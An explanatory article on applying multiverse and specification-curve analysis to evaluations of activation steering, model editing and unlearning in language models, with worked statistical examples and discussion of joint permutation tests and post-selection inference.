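# Multiverse analysis of steering, editing and unlearning evaluations

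## Why can one experiment on a model give several answers?

Multiverse analysis is a way to check how much a finding depends on the analyst's decisions. The analyst lists the defensible ways to get from raw data to a conclusion, tries all of them and reports every result. The method developed in psychology, but it also suits experiments in which researchers change a trained language model and then measure whether the change worked. Such a change is an *intervention*, and one complete set of choices that turns an experiment into a result is a *specification*.

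Even a measurement with no intervention can give several answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one model, recorded in the experiment's journal as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Only the prompt and the scoring changed.

| Prompt | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no worked examples | Model writes a reply; a program extracts the letter | 77.2% |
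| Chat template, five worked examples | Model writes a reply; a program extracts the letter | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five worked examples | Analyst compares the probabilities of the answer options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Analyst compares the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply | 21.1% |

The scoring method explains the last row, which looks like total ignorance because random guessing among four options would get about 25%. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. In first-position scoring, the analyst doesn't have the model write an answer, but looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and counts the highest as the model's answer. This works if the model is about to write a letter, as it usually is when a plain text prompt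 ends in "Answer:". With a chat template, the layout of speaker markers that developers use to train a model for conversation, the model tends to begin a conversational reply instead.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways first-token scoring can go wrong. If the model is about to write "I believe the answer is A", the scorer ranks four letters when the model's next word would have been "I". If the model starts with "A possible answer could be C", the scorer mistakes the first word for the answer and records A. Verma attributes the problem with Qwen3-14B to a prompt format that did not reliably put the answer letter at the position being scored, but did not isolate the mechanism further.

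The distortion varies a lot between models, so there is no standard correction to subtract. Verma found that the two ways of scoring differed by 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 on Mistral-7B. When Cappelletti and colleagues started each model's reply with a phrase announcing an answer, Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, while Qwen-2-7B's went from 68.9% to 69.1%. An earlier comparison, *My Answer is C* (2024), found that first-token scores heavily misrepresent what conversational models write and are more sensitive to the prompt format.

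The 56-point spread overstates the analytic uncertainty in MMLU accuracy, because it includes a fourth configuration that nobody who had read a few of the model's replies would defend. The spread among the other three is two points, which is the right measure of that uncertainty and is still enough to reorder models whose scores differ by a point.

### Steering, editing and unlearning

An intervention adds more choices, because the analyst has to decide how to change the model as well as how to measure it.

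*Steering* shifts a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a direction to its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it processes text. It can make a model talk like a pirate, for example, which is one of the 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), along with personality traits and deception. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a strength coefficient and adds the result at that layer when the model processes a new prompt. In the notation of *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the activation **h** becomes **h** + λ**v**, where **v** is the direction and λ the strength. If one team first rescales **v** to a standard length and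 another does not, the same λ changes the activations by different amounts. The choice of test prompts matters too, because the effect can weaken or even reverse on some inputs, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes from earlier work.

*Model editing* changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a specific factual question. Asked which planet Ulysses Colles is on, an edited model might answer Venus instead of Mars. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) includes this question in an editing test that uses the three usual scores. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer, generality measures whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. All three are based on ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the expected answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's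 output. The same output could be scored differently by an exact-match rule or a human reader.

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. For example, a model that has unlearned the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim should no longer be able to answer questions about whether Al-Hashim's books exist in languages other than English. The usual set-up, described in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), has a *forget set* of data that the model should unlearn and a *retain set* for checking whether it has lost anything else. Judging success also requires something to compare the unlearned model with. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) uses both the model before unlearning and a *retain model*, which was never trained on the forget set.

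### From the intervention to the verdict

Different as these techniques are, their evaluations run through much the same stages, and the analyst makes a choice at every one of them.

| Stage | What happens | Where the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | The analyst picks a model and test items | Model size and version; which behaviours, facts or documents; how many |
| Intervention | The analyst changes the model | Layer and strength for steering; algorithm and settings for editing; length of training for unlearning |
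| Prompt | Each test item becomes input text | Template, wording, worked examples and their order |
| Generation | The model writes a reply, or the analyst reads off probabilities | Length limit, random or deterministic output, software |
| Scoring | A rule, a program or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another's output) turns each reply into a number | Extraction rule, metric, judge; whether to feed the model the correct earlier words of the answer (*teacher forcing*) |
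| Threshold | The analyst turns numbers into success or failure | Where the cut-off lies |
| Normalisation | The analyst puts scores on a common scale | What counts as 0 and what as 1 |
| Aggregation | Many scores become one | Mean, median or worst case; weights for subgroups |
| Baseline | The analyst compares the result with a reference | Unchanged model, retain model or a placebo intervention |

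The order varies in practice (some analysts normalise before they apply a threshold), and that is a choice as well.

Verma's other experiments measured how much choices in the middle of this pipeline change the score. Qwen3-8B's score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orderings of the same five worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per reply and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma then ran three answer-extraction programs on a single set of GSM8K replies and got scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. Verma also cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running models.

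Some of these gaps shrink on closer inspection, as the MMLU gap did. Eight tokens are too few to solve a problem, and accuracy is nearly flat from 512 tokens upwards. The extraction rule behind the 54.6% treated intermediate arithmetic as the final answer, and the other two rules differ by 2.5 points. The effect of the order of worked examples is harder to dismiss because no order is more correct than another. Five orders on one model are too few to establish the typical size of this effect, but they show that the order can change the result.

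The later stages can change the conclusion even when the model and its replies stay the same. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of the questions on the forget set correctly before unlearning and 45% afterwards, while a retain model gets 30% by general plausibility alone. One analyst reports that unlearning halved the model's accuracy. Another uses a scale like the one in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, where 0 matches the ideal reference model and 1 matches the model before unlearning, and gets (45 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.25. That score counts as a success if the threshold is below 0.3, but as a failure if it is below 0.2.

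Two defensible choices at each of nine stages make 2⁹ = 512 specifications, and a published evaluation typically reports one or a handful. Writing a specification out as a list of settings shows the choices that a sentence like "we measured accuracy" leaves out. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) does this with eight settings for a related kind of experiment.

### Researcher degrees of freedom and the garden of forking paths

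Psychologists ran into this problem well before AI researchers did. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. For example, in about 30 articles from a single journal, they found that the cut-offs for reaction times considered too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and that some articles used rules based on percentages or standard deviations instead. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the result they prefer.

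Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect to see how much harm this does. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time without any real effect, so a single test planned in advance should give a false positive in 5% of such experiments. They gave their simulated researcher several analyses to choose from and counted how often at least one was significant. Each figure comes from 15,000 simulated samples.

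| Freedom | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Choose between two correlated outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" also reports an experiment with 20 students that used flexibility in data collection and analysis to obtain the "significant" result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger. The same can happen in steering research. A team that tries several layers, strengths and judges, then reports the combination with the largest shift on the same prompts used to choose it, will find some shift even for a direction that does nothing in particular.

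A natural reply is that honest researchers don't do this: they look at their data and run one sensible analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this is not enough. They write *y* for the data, φ for the analytic choices and T for the resulting test, and separate four procedures:

- T(*y*): there is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- T(*y*; φ): several tests are possible, and the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
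- T(*y*; φ(*y*)): the researcher runs a single test, but would have chosen a different one had the data looked different.
- T(*y*; φ_best): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

In their view, most researchers follow the procedure with φ(*y*). When criticized, they think they are being accused of φ_best, and they defend themselves as though they had fixed φ beforehand. The "garden" is the set of analyses the researcher would have run if the data had been different.

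Analyses that nobody ran matter because a significance test depends on what would happen if the study were repeated. The 5% threshold is how often a procedure would raise a false alarm if someone repeated the whole study many times with no effect present. The random patterns would differ in each repetition, and a researcher who adapts the analysis to the pattern would get a new chance of significance each time. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher could reasonably choose either analysis after seeing the data, and would need to run only one.

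The same thing happens when an analyst reads steered outputs before settling the analysis. Suppose the replies at the highest steering strength look garbled, so the analyst drops that strength and finds an effect at the others. If the effect had appeared only at the highest strength, the analyst could have argued just as sincerely that weaker steering was not a real test.

Gelman and Loken note that multiplicity does little harm where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement is precise. Some interventions on models have large effects, and test prompts cost less than human participants, so false alarms should often be less of a problem than they were in psychology. But a true effect can still look large under one specification and small under another.

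### Why more data does not settle it

Most evaluations that report any uncertainty report *sampling error*, which is how much the result would change with a different random draw of test items. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (Vasishth and Nicenboim, 2016) explains the usual measure, the *standard error*. If a researcher drew many samples of size *n* and took the mean of each, those means would scatter around the true value, and the standard error is their standard deviation. It equals σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of single observations, so it shrinks as *n* grows.

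For a model that gets about 76% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000), or roughly 1.4 percentage points. With 4,000 questions it would be 0.7. The extra questions would make each specification's score more precise, but they would not remove the variation across specifications. They would not bring the 21.1% any closer to the 77.2%, and they would probably leave most of the 34-point range between orders of worked examples in place. Readers therefore cannot tell from a narrow error bar around a single published score what a different template or threshold would have produced.

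Fixing the analysis in advance doesn't remove this variation either. A *pre-registration*, a public and dated analysis plan, prevents researchers from choosing a method after seeing its result, but it isn't a reason to think the chosen method is more correct than the others.

### What happened when researchers took the other paths

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) revisits an earlier study, co-written by Cassee, of whether code reviews changed in 685 GitHub projects after they adopted continuous integration, in which software automatically builds and tests each proposed change. The original study found that reviewers wrote fewer comments while the number of changes to the code stayed the same. It compared a trend line fitted to the period before adoption with one fitted to the period after.

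Cassee and Feldt identified nine decisions in that analysis, including the number and length of the time periods, how many days around the adoption date to leave out, how to average and how to round. They reran it under 3,072 combinations of these decisions, which they call universes. Six universes, or 0.2%, matched the original on all four outcomes. The rest were split roughly evenly between those where at least one original claim lost its support, those where at least one result contradicted the original, and those where at least one statistical model could not fit the data. Using a specification curve, which plots each result alongside the choices that produced it, they found that the length of the time period mattered most. Changing it alone altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases, compared with about 2% for rounding.

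The 0.2% overstates the fragility somewhat. A full match required the right sign and significance for three quantities in each of four models. For each of the two outcomes about comments, considered on its own, about 20% of universes matched. Universes in which a model fails to fit would rarely be published. Some combinations also seem to test a different claim, because twelve seven-day periods cover 84 days and the original claim was about the situation a year after adoption. All six matching universes used 45-day periods, although the original study used 30-day ones, which implies that some of the mismatch came from the rerun itself, not from the alternative choices. Still, a finding that depends this heavily on the length of a time period needs a reason for that length, and none of the 14 comparable studies that Cassee and Feldt reviewed gave one.

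One case can't show how common the problem is, especially one picked partly because the method leaves so much freedom. To study more cases, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many collaborators took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They chose one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts, who tested it as they saw fit. The 457 analysts did 504 re-analyses.

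Of these re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. All re-analysts upheld the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims, while more than half upheld it for 80. Unanimous agreement is less common because one dissenting analyst is enough to prevent it. If each of five analysts independently had a 0.74 probability of upholding the original conclusion, all five would do so about 22% of the time. The actual 34% suggests that disagreement is concentrated in certain studies.

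Effect sizes were less stable than conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted results to Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Only 34% of the re-analyses were within 0.05 of the original value, and 57% were within 0.20. Results were no more stable in studies with large samples, as one would expect if sampling error is not the cause. Self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference either. Experiments were more robust than observational studies, probably because they leave the analyst fewer decisions. This is mildly encouraging for work on language models, where the researcher controls the intervention, although the pipeline from prompt to score reintroduces many decisions.

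These numbers could be too high or too low. The analysts had read the original paper, which may have led them to use similar methods, but some may have chosen different methods because they wanted to find something new. Some of the disagreement may also come from weak analyses rather than equally good ones. Five analysts per dataset can only sample the range of reasonable choices. A multiverse analysis covers that range more systematically and does not need many volunteers, but it includes only the options that one team thought of, and the number of combinations grows with each option.

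## How does a multiverse analysis work, step by step?

The procedure has seven steps. The analyst states the claim, lists the decisions and the options for each, removes combinations that make no sense, runs every remaining specification, plots the results, summarises them and works out which decisions made them vary. The specifications left after the third step form the *multiverse*.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) identifies Edward Leamer's 1983 *extreme bounds analysis* as the closest forerunner. An economist fits a regression with every possible combination of control variables and accepts a relationship as robust only if it is statistically significant in all of them, so a single odd combination can disqualify a finding. Xavier Sala-i-Martin's more lenient 1997 variant uses a weighted average of the test results. Both approaches vary only the control variables.

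*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) examines the earlier choices researchers make when they convert raw answers into a dataset. It re-examines a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The result was significant in the first of the original studies, which had 275 women. Its p-value, the probability that has to be below 5%, was 0.012. The original researchers had to make decisions such as which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" was single. Steegen and colleagues found five such decisions, built 120 datasets from the different options and got a significant result in 7.

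Steegen and colleagues want to show readers how fragile a result is and which choices it depends on, and they deliberately don't draw an overall conclusion. Simonsohn and colleagues, who published the final version of their method as *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), also want to know whether the results taken together are compatible with no effect, so they add a significance test for the whole set. The names have since merged, and Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) recommend "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term in *Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines.

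### From a claim to a set of specifications

The analyst must first name the *estimand*, the exact quantity the evaluation is meant to measure, because a claim like "steering works" is too vague to test. If a team claims that steering makes a model write more formally, for example, the estimand could be the change, in percentage points, in the share of formal replies to everyday requests, at one layer and one strength. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) makes a shared target a basic requirement, because otherwise a gap between two specifications may only mean that they measure different things. If half the specifications scored politeness, the analyst could learn little from the spread of results about how well anyone had measured formality.

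Next, the team lists its decisions. It has two prompt templates (plain text and chat) and three ways to score a reply: LLM judge A, LLM judge B and a list of formal words. The judges rate formality from 1 to 10, and the team could count a reply as formal from 6 upwards or from 8 upwards. Deciding which options belong on the list is difficult, but suppose that all of these do.

Multiplying the options gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The word list gives only a yes or no, so it has no cut-off to vary, and two of the 12 combinations duplicate others, which leaves ten. Real multiverses also shrink. Steegen and colleagues started with 180 combinations for the first fertility study and dropped 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their cycles. *Multiverse to inform neurological research*, a study of neurological patients,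 began with 25,600 possible comparisons and kept the 18,898 that had at least five patients in each group. Short and colleagues advise checking whole combinations as well as single options, because two reasonable choices can clash. For example, aggressive removal of outliers may be fine in a large sample but not in a small one that has to support a complex model. They also ask analysts to record what they removed and why, because readers otherwise can't tell whether an exclusion was sensible or just convenient.

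The team then runs all ten specifications on the same prompts. It only has to generate four sets of replies, steered and unsteered under each of the two templates, because a program can rescore saved replies. The team should keep the score of every reply, not just the averages, because the tests described below use the individual scores. If there are too many specifications to run, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of a few thousand.

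### The specification curve

Here are the invented results in order of size. Assume that an effect is statistically significant if it exceeds 4 points in either direction.

| Effect (points) | Template | Scoring | Cut-off | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Chat | Judge B | 8 | Backfires |
| −1 | Chat | Judge A | 8 | No clear effect |
| 2 | Chat | Word list | none | No clear effect |
| 3 | Plain | Word list | none | No clear effect |
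| 7 | Chat | Judge B | 6 | Works |
| 7 | Plain | Judge B | 8 | Works |
| 11 | Chat | Judge A | 6 | Works |
| 11 | Plain | Judge A | 8 | Works |
| 11 | Plain | Judge B | 6 | Works |
| 15 | Plain | Judge A | 6 | Works |

A *specification curve* plots this table. The upper panel shows one dot per specification, ordered from the smallest effect to the largest. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark under every dot whose specification uses it. If an option's marks bunch at one end, that option is associated with small or large effects. In the table, the two lowest results both combine the chat template with a cut-off of 8.

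Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated the plot on a much-disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified five main decisions, including which storms to exclude as outliers, how to measure the femininity of a name and what type of regression to run, which gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from about one fewer death to 12 more. Most were positive, as predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. Negative estimates required an unusual combination of choices, such as using the logarithm of storm damage while ignoring the year.

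The journal that published the hurricane study also printed four critiques, each with its own preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that it could have printed nearly 1,700 such critiques and 37 replies defending the finding. The curve made much of that dispute unnecessary. Even readers who accepted the original study's choices about which storms to include and how to treat damage could see that changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant.

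The dots for thousands of specifications don't fit in one plot, so the hurricane plot shows only the 50 specifications with the lowest effects, the 50 with the highest and a random 200 of the others. An alternative in the 2020 supplement draws a smoothed line for each option, showing how common it is among specifications with effects of a similar size. About half of the specifications with the lowest hurricane effects ignored the year, compared with about a fifth of those near the median. Short and colleagues add that a specification curve is poorly suited to showing differences in the order of steps. Evaluations of models also differ in this order.

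### Summarising the spread

Five numbers cover most of what a reader needs. In the example:

- The median effect is 7 points.
- The share of specifications with the claimed sign is 8 out of 10.
- The share that have the claimed sign and also pass a significance test is 6 out of 10.
- The *modal share*, the fraction of specifications that give the most common conclusion, is 0.6.
- The *flip rate*, the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions, is also 0.6.

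To calculate the last two, the analyst sorts the N specifications into classes by conclusion and counts the number n_c in each class c. The modal share is the largest n_c divided by N. For the flip rate, the chance that the first specification drawn belongs to class c is n_c/N, and the chance that the second one does too is (n_c − 1)/(N − 1). Adding up these products over all classes gives the probability of agreement, so the flip rate is

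F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose steering works under six of ten specifications, has no clear effect under three and backfires under one. Then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6.

The two measures agree by coincidence. If the four dissenting specifications all showed no clear effect, the modal share would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would fall to 0.53. If all four differed from one another, the flip rate would rise to 0.67. The modal share measures only the size of the majority, while the flip rate also depends on how divided the minority is.

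Both depend on where the analyst sets the cutoffs between conclusions. Here, effects of 3.9 and 4.1 points count as a disagreement, while 7 and 15 count as agreement. It therefore helps to report the range of effects too, which is 20 points in this case. Saraceno and Calcagnì note that even the range ignores how uncertain each estimate is, and propose representing each specification by a probability distribution and measuring the distances between the distributions. For a reader of an ordinary evaluation, an error bar on every dot shows much of that uncertainty.

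None of these shares is the probability that the claim is true. Short and colleagues distinguish the sampling error within a specification, which has a probabilistic meaning, from the range across specifications, which is a set of possibilities. Appearing in more specifications doesn't make a result more likely to be correct. Suppose the team added a second word list, almost identical to the first, and got 2 and 3 points again. The modal share would drop from 0.6 to 0.5, even though the team had learned nothing new about steering.

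### Why counting significant results is not a test

If steering had no effect, about 5% of specifications would be significant by chance, but finding 60% would be strong evidence of an effect only if each specification used fresh data. The specifications all use the same prompts and often the same replies. If the steered replies happen to include a few unusually formal ones, judge A and judge B will both detect them, under both cut-offs. Short and colleagues call this *pseudoreplication*, meaning that the analyst tests the same variation repeatedly and treats the results as separate.

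*Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, a study of brain activity, compares the share of significant results with the 5% expected by chance. It uses a binomial test, which assumes that the results are independent. For a subset of 288 specifications, a share above about 7.6% counts as more than chance. But if the 288 consisted of six independent groups of 48 whose members always agreed, one false positive group would raise the share to 17%. With no real effect, at least one group would be a false positive 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶), about five times the test's nominal rate of 5%.

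Agreement on the sign can mislead in the same way. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment in which researchers applied for real jobs with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively Black names. All 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for those names. If the specifications were independent coin tosses, they would almost never all agree by chance. But the p-value for this agreement was 0.125, because unanimous agreement was common even in data with no real link between name and callback.

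### The joint permutation test

The way round this is to find out how the entire curve behaves when there is no effect, with all the dependence left in. Simonsohn and colleagues do this by shuffling:

1. Choose one number to summarise the curve, such as the median effect or the number of significant results with the dominant sign (the sign that most estimates share).
2. Shuffle the randomly assigned variable. For the hurricanes, each storm keeps its deaths, damage and year but gets the name of another storm.
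3. Run all the specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the summary number.
4. Repeat many times. Simonsohn and colleagues used 500 shuffles.
5. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled datasets with a summary at least as extreme as the real one, with exact ties counted as half.

Any link between names and deaths in the shuffled data is accidental, so those curves show what chance alone can produce. Every specification uses the same shuffled names, so similar specifications still give similar results. In the hurricane data, 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least 37 significant specifications, which gives p = 425/500 = 0.85. The table lists this with the other results.

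| Claim | Median effect | Specifications with the predicted sign | Specifications with that sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
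| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

The test tolerates faulty specifications. For a simulation in their 2020 supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues used a regression model that did not suit the data and wrongly found an effect more than 40% of the time. The joint test on five such regressions had a false-positive rate at or slightly above the intended 5%, because the resampled datasets went through the same faulty regressions.

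It does require *exchangeability*, meaning that if there were no effect, any storm could have had any other storm's name. This assumption is safe for the résumés, where the researchers assigned names at random, but less safe for hurricanes, because the naming system changed in 1979 and early storms could not have received the full range of later names. For data without random assignment, analysts can resample instead. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* subtracts each specification's estimated effect from the outcomes, so that no effect remains, and then draws random rows. It uses the same rows for every specification, which again preserves the dependence between their estimates.

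### Adapting the test to steering, editing and unlearning

The following is an adaptation of the joint test to interventions on models, not part of the method of Simonsohn and colleagues.

In an experiment on a model, unlike in the hurricane data, the analyst can observe every test item both with and without the intervention. Under specification k, d_ik is the score of item i with the intervention minus its score without it. The estimated effect under that specification is the average of d_ik over the n items. If the intervention had no systematic effect, the labels "treated" and "untreated" would be arbitrary for each item, and swapping them would turn d_ik into −d_ik.

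So the analyst tosses a coin for each item and, on heads, swaps its treated and untreated outcomes in all specifications at once. In symbols, each item gets a random sign s_i of +1 or −1, and the effect under specification k becomes

T_k* = (1/n) Σ s_i d_ik.

The sign has no subscript k because the same coin tosses must apply to every specification. If the analyst tossed new coins for each one, the specifications would become nearly independent and the test would repeat the mistake of the binomial test. After each round of swaps, the analyst recalculates the whole curve and its summary number, then compares the real curve with the curves from a few thousand rounds. The replies are already on disk, so the model doesn't have to run again. If a specification does more than average differences, such as dividing by the pre-unlearning score, the analyst should swap the raw outcomes and repeat the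 full calculation.

The test must swap related items together, such as five paraphrases of one question. If the team chose the steering strength using the same items, each round of swaps must also repeat that choice. The test treats items as the only source of random variation. An unlearning experiment usually trains one model and asks it hundreds of questions, so the test can show that this model changed but not that another training run would also produce a change.

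A more basic limitation is that "no effect at all" is often an uninteresting hypothesis. Adding any large vector to a model's activations will change its text, and garbled text may well score differently on formality. A more demanding test compares the intervention with a *placebo intervention*, a change of matched size that should have no specific effect, such as steering with a random vector of the same length, an edit that inserts an unrelated fact, or an equally long unlearning run on data unconnected to the forget set.

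To use placebos as the null, the analyst creates B of them, runs each through every specification and calculates the same summary number as for the real intervention. If b placebos do at least as well as the real intervention, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 19 placebos the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. Each placebo requires new replies, and for unlearning a new training run, so this takes far more compute than swapping labels.

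The reliability of the result depends on the placebos. If the team tried ten layers for the real direction and kept the best, it should do the same for each placebo. A random direction may also be too weak a placebo, because a direction computed from real activations probably affects the model more than an arbitrary one of the same length. A stricter placebo for steering uses the same contrasting prompts as the real direction but shuffles the formal and informal labels before computing the difference.

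### What a rejected null does and does not establish

A small joint p-value means that the curve as a whole would be surprising if no specification had a real effect. The analyst can conclude that at least one does, but not which one, how many or how large the effect is. In the invented example, the joint test could strongly reject the null while two randomly chosen specifications disagreed 60% of the time. With thousands of test prompts, even an effect too small to matter can produce a tiny p-value. The test also can't detect a bad estimand. If every scoring method scores long replies as formal, all the specifications will agree because they are picking up length instead of formality.

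A large p-value does not prove that there is no effect, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The result can also depend on the summary statistic. The claim that applicants with Black names benefit less from a better résumé is significant at the 5% level on the median effect but not on the other two statistics. An analyst who picks the statistic after seeing the results regains the freedom that the multiverse was supposed to remove.

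### Testing a single specification after seeing them all

Researchers usually want to say more than that steering works under at least one specification. After looking at all ten results, they may want to report that it works under judge A with the plain template. An ordinary p-value for that specification is no longer valid, because they could have picked whichever result looked best.

*Post-selection inference* corrects for this. In *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, Vesely and Andreella (2026) build on PIMA, Girardi and colleagues' 2024 method, to answer three questions: whether any specification has an effect, the minimum number that do, and which ones. They note that specification-curve analysis addresses only the first. Their adjusted p-values control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of making at least one false claim among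 all the specifications. Researchers can choose a specification after seeing the results and keep this error guarantee.

PIMA uses random sign flips similar to those above, applied to each observation's contribution to the test statistic. In a simple version of the adjustment, the analyst records the largest effect in either direction across all specifications in each round of flips. Suppose that all ten specifications in the example are equally precise, and that this maximum exceeds 6 points in only 5% of rounds. A search through all ten for the largest effect would then rarely find more than 6 points by chance. Six effects are 7 points or more, so the team can claim an effect in at least six specifications and name them. The −5 effect falls short of the threshold, although it was significant on its own. Because the flips preserve the dependence between specifications, this method loses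 less statistical power than the common Bonferroni correction, which would divide the 5% threshold by ten as if no two specifications overlapped.

The original PIMA assumes that observations are independent, which fails when an evaluation has several replies per prompt or several questions per document. PIMAX summarises each cluster and then tests the summaries, so it doesn't need a detailed model of how observations within a cluster are related. Vesely and Andreella warn that very small clusters can give biased or unstable summaries. The adjustment applies only to the p-value, not to the effect size, so a team that reports the 15 points from the top of the curve will probably overstate the effect of steering, even if that effect is real.

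### Which decisions caused the spread?

Many evaluations already include a robustness check in which the researchers change one setting at a time. In the example, the most favourable specification (plain template, judge A, cut-off of 6) gives an effect of 15 points. Switching to the chat template, switching to judge B and raising the cut-off to 8 each reduce the effect to 11 points, so all three checks confirm that steering works. But making all three changes together gives −5 points, a significant effect in the wrong direction. If the separate losses added up, the effect would be 15 − 4 − 4 − 4 = 3 points.

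The checks miss this because the template and the cut-off *interact*. Raising the cut-off lowers the result by 4 points with the plain template and by 12 with the chat template. A check that changes only one setting can't detect this, since it leaves either the template or the cut-off at its starting value.

A full multiverse lets us separate such effects. If we leave out the word list for now, eight specifications remain, one for each combination of two templates, two judges and two cut-offs. Their results have a mean of 7 points and a variance of 40. The mean is 11 for the plain template and 3 for chat, and the variance of those two means is 16. The template's *main effect*, its influence averaged over the other choices, therefore accounts for 16/40 = 40% of the variance. The same calculation gives 40% for the cut-off and 10% for the judge. The remaining 10% comes from the interaction between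 template and cut-off.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, generalise this calculation in a framework called DECIDE. They describe a specification as a choice c_i for decision i plus a *background* b, the choices for everything else, and write f(c_i, b) for its result. To measure a decision's total importance, the analyst measures how much the result varies across its options for each background, then averages that variation over the backgrounds. To measure its main importance, the analyst first averages each option's results over the backgrounds, then measures how much those averages vary across the options.

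For the template, the four backgrounds give the pairs 15 and 11, 11 and −1, 11 and 7, and 7 and −5. Their variances are 4, 36, 4 and 36, with a mean of 20. Dividing by the total variance of 40 gives the template a total importance of 50%, made up of its 40% main effect and 10% from the interaction. The cut-off also gets 50% and the judge 10%. These add up to 110% because the interaction counts towards both decisions involved. When the analyst uses means and variances, the results equal *Sobol' indices*, an established tool for tracing uncertainty in a model's output to its inputs. DECIDE also allows other measures, such as the largest range over all backgrounds, which flags a decision that is usually harmless but disastrous in one configuration.

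A cut-off applies to the judges but not to the word list, so under the framework the analyst calculates the cut-off's importance using only the specifications that have one. The analyst also reports what share of the multiverse these specifications make up, which here is eight out of ten.

A common shortcut is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the decisions and use its coefficients to measure each decision's importance. Rewolinski and colleagues show that this can fail badly when decisions interact. In their toy multiverse, switching either of two interacting decisions always changes accuracy by 5 points, but the direction depends on the other decision, so the changes average to zero. A third decision always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. The regression gives the two interacting decisions zero importance and ranks the third one first, while DECIDE ranks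 all three correctly.

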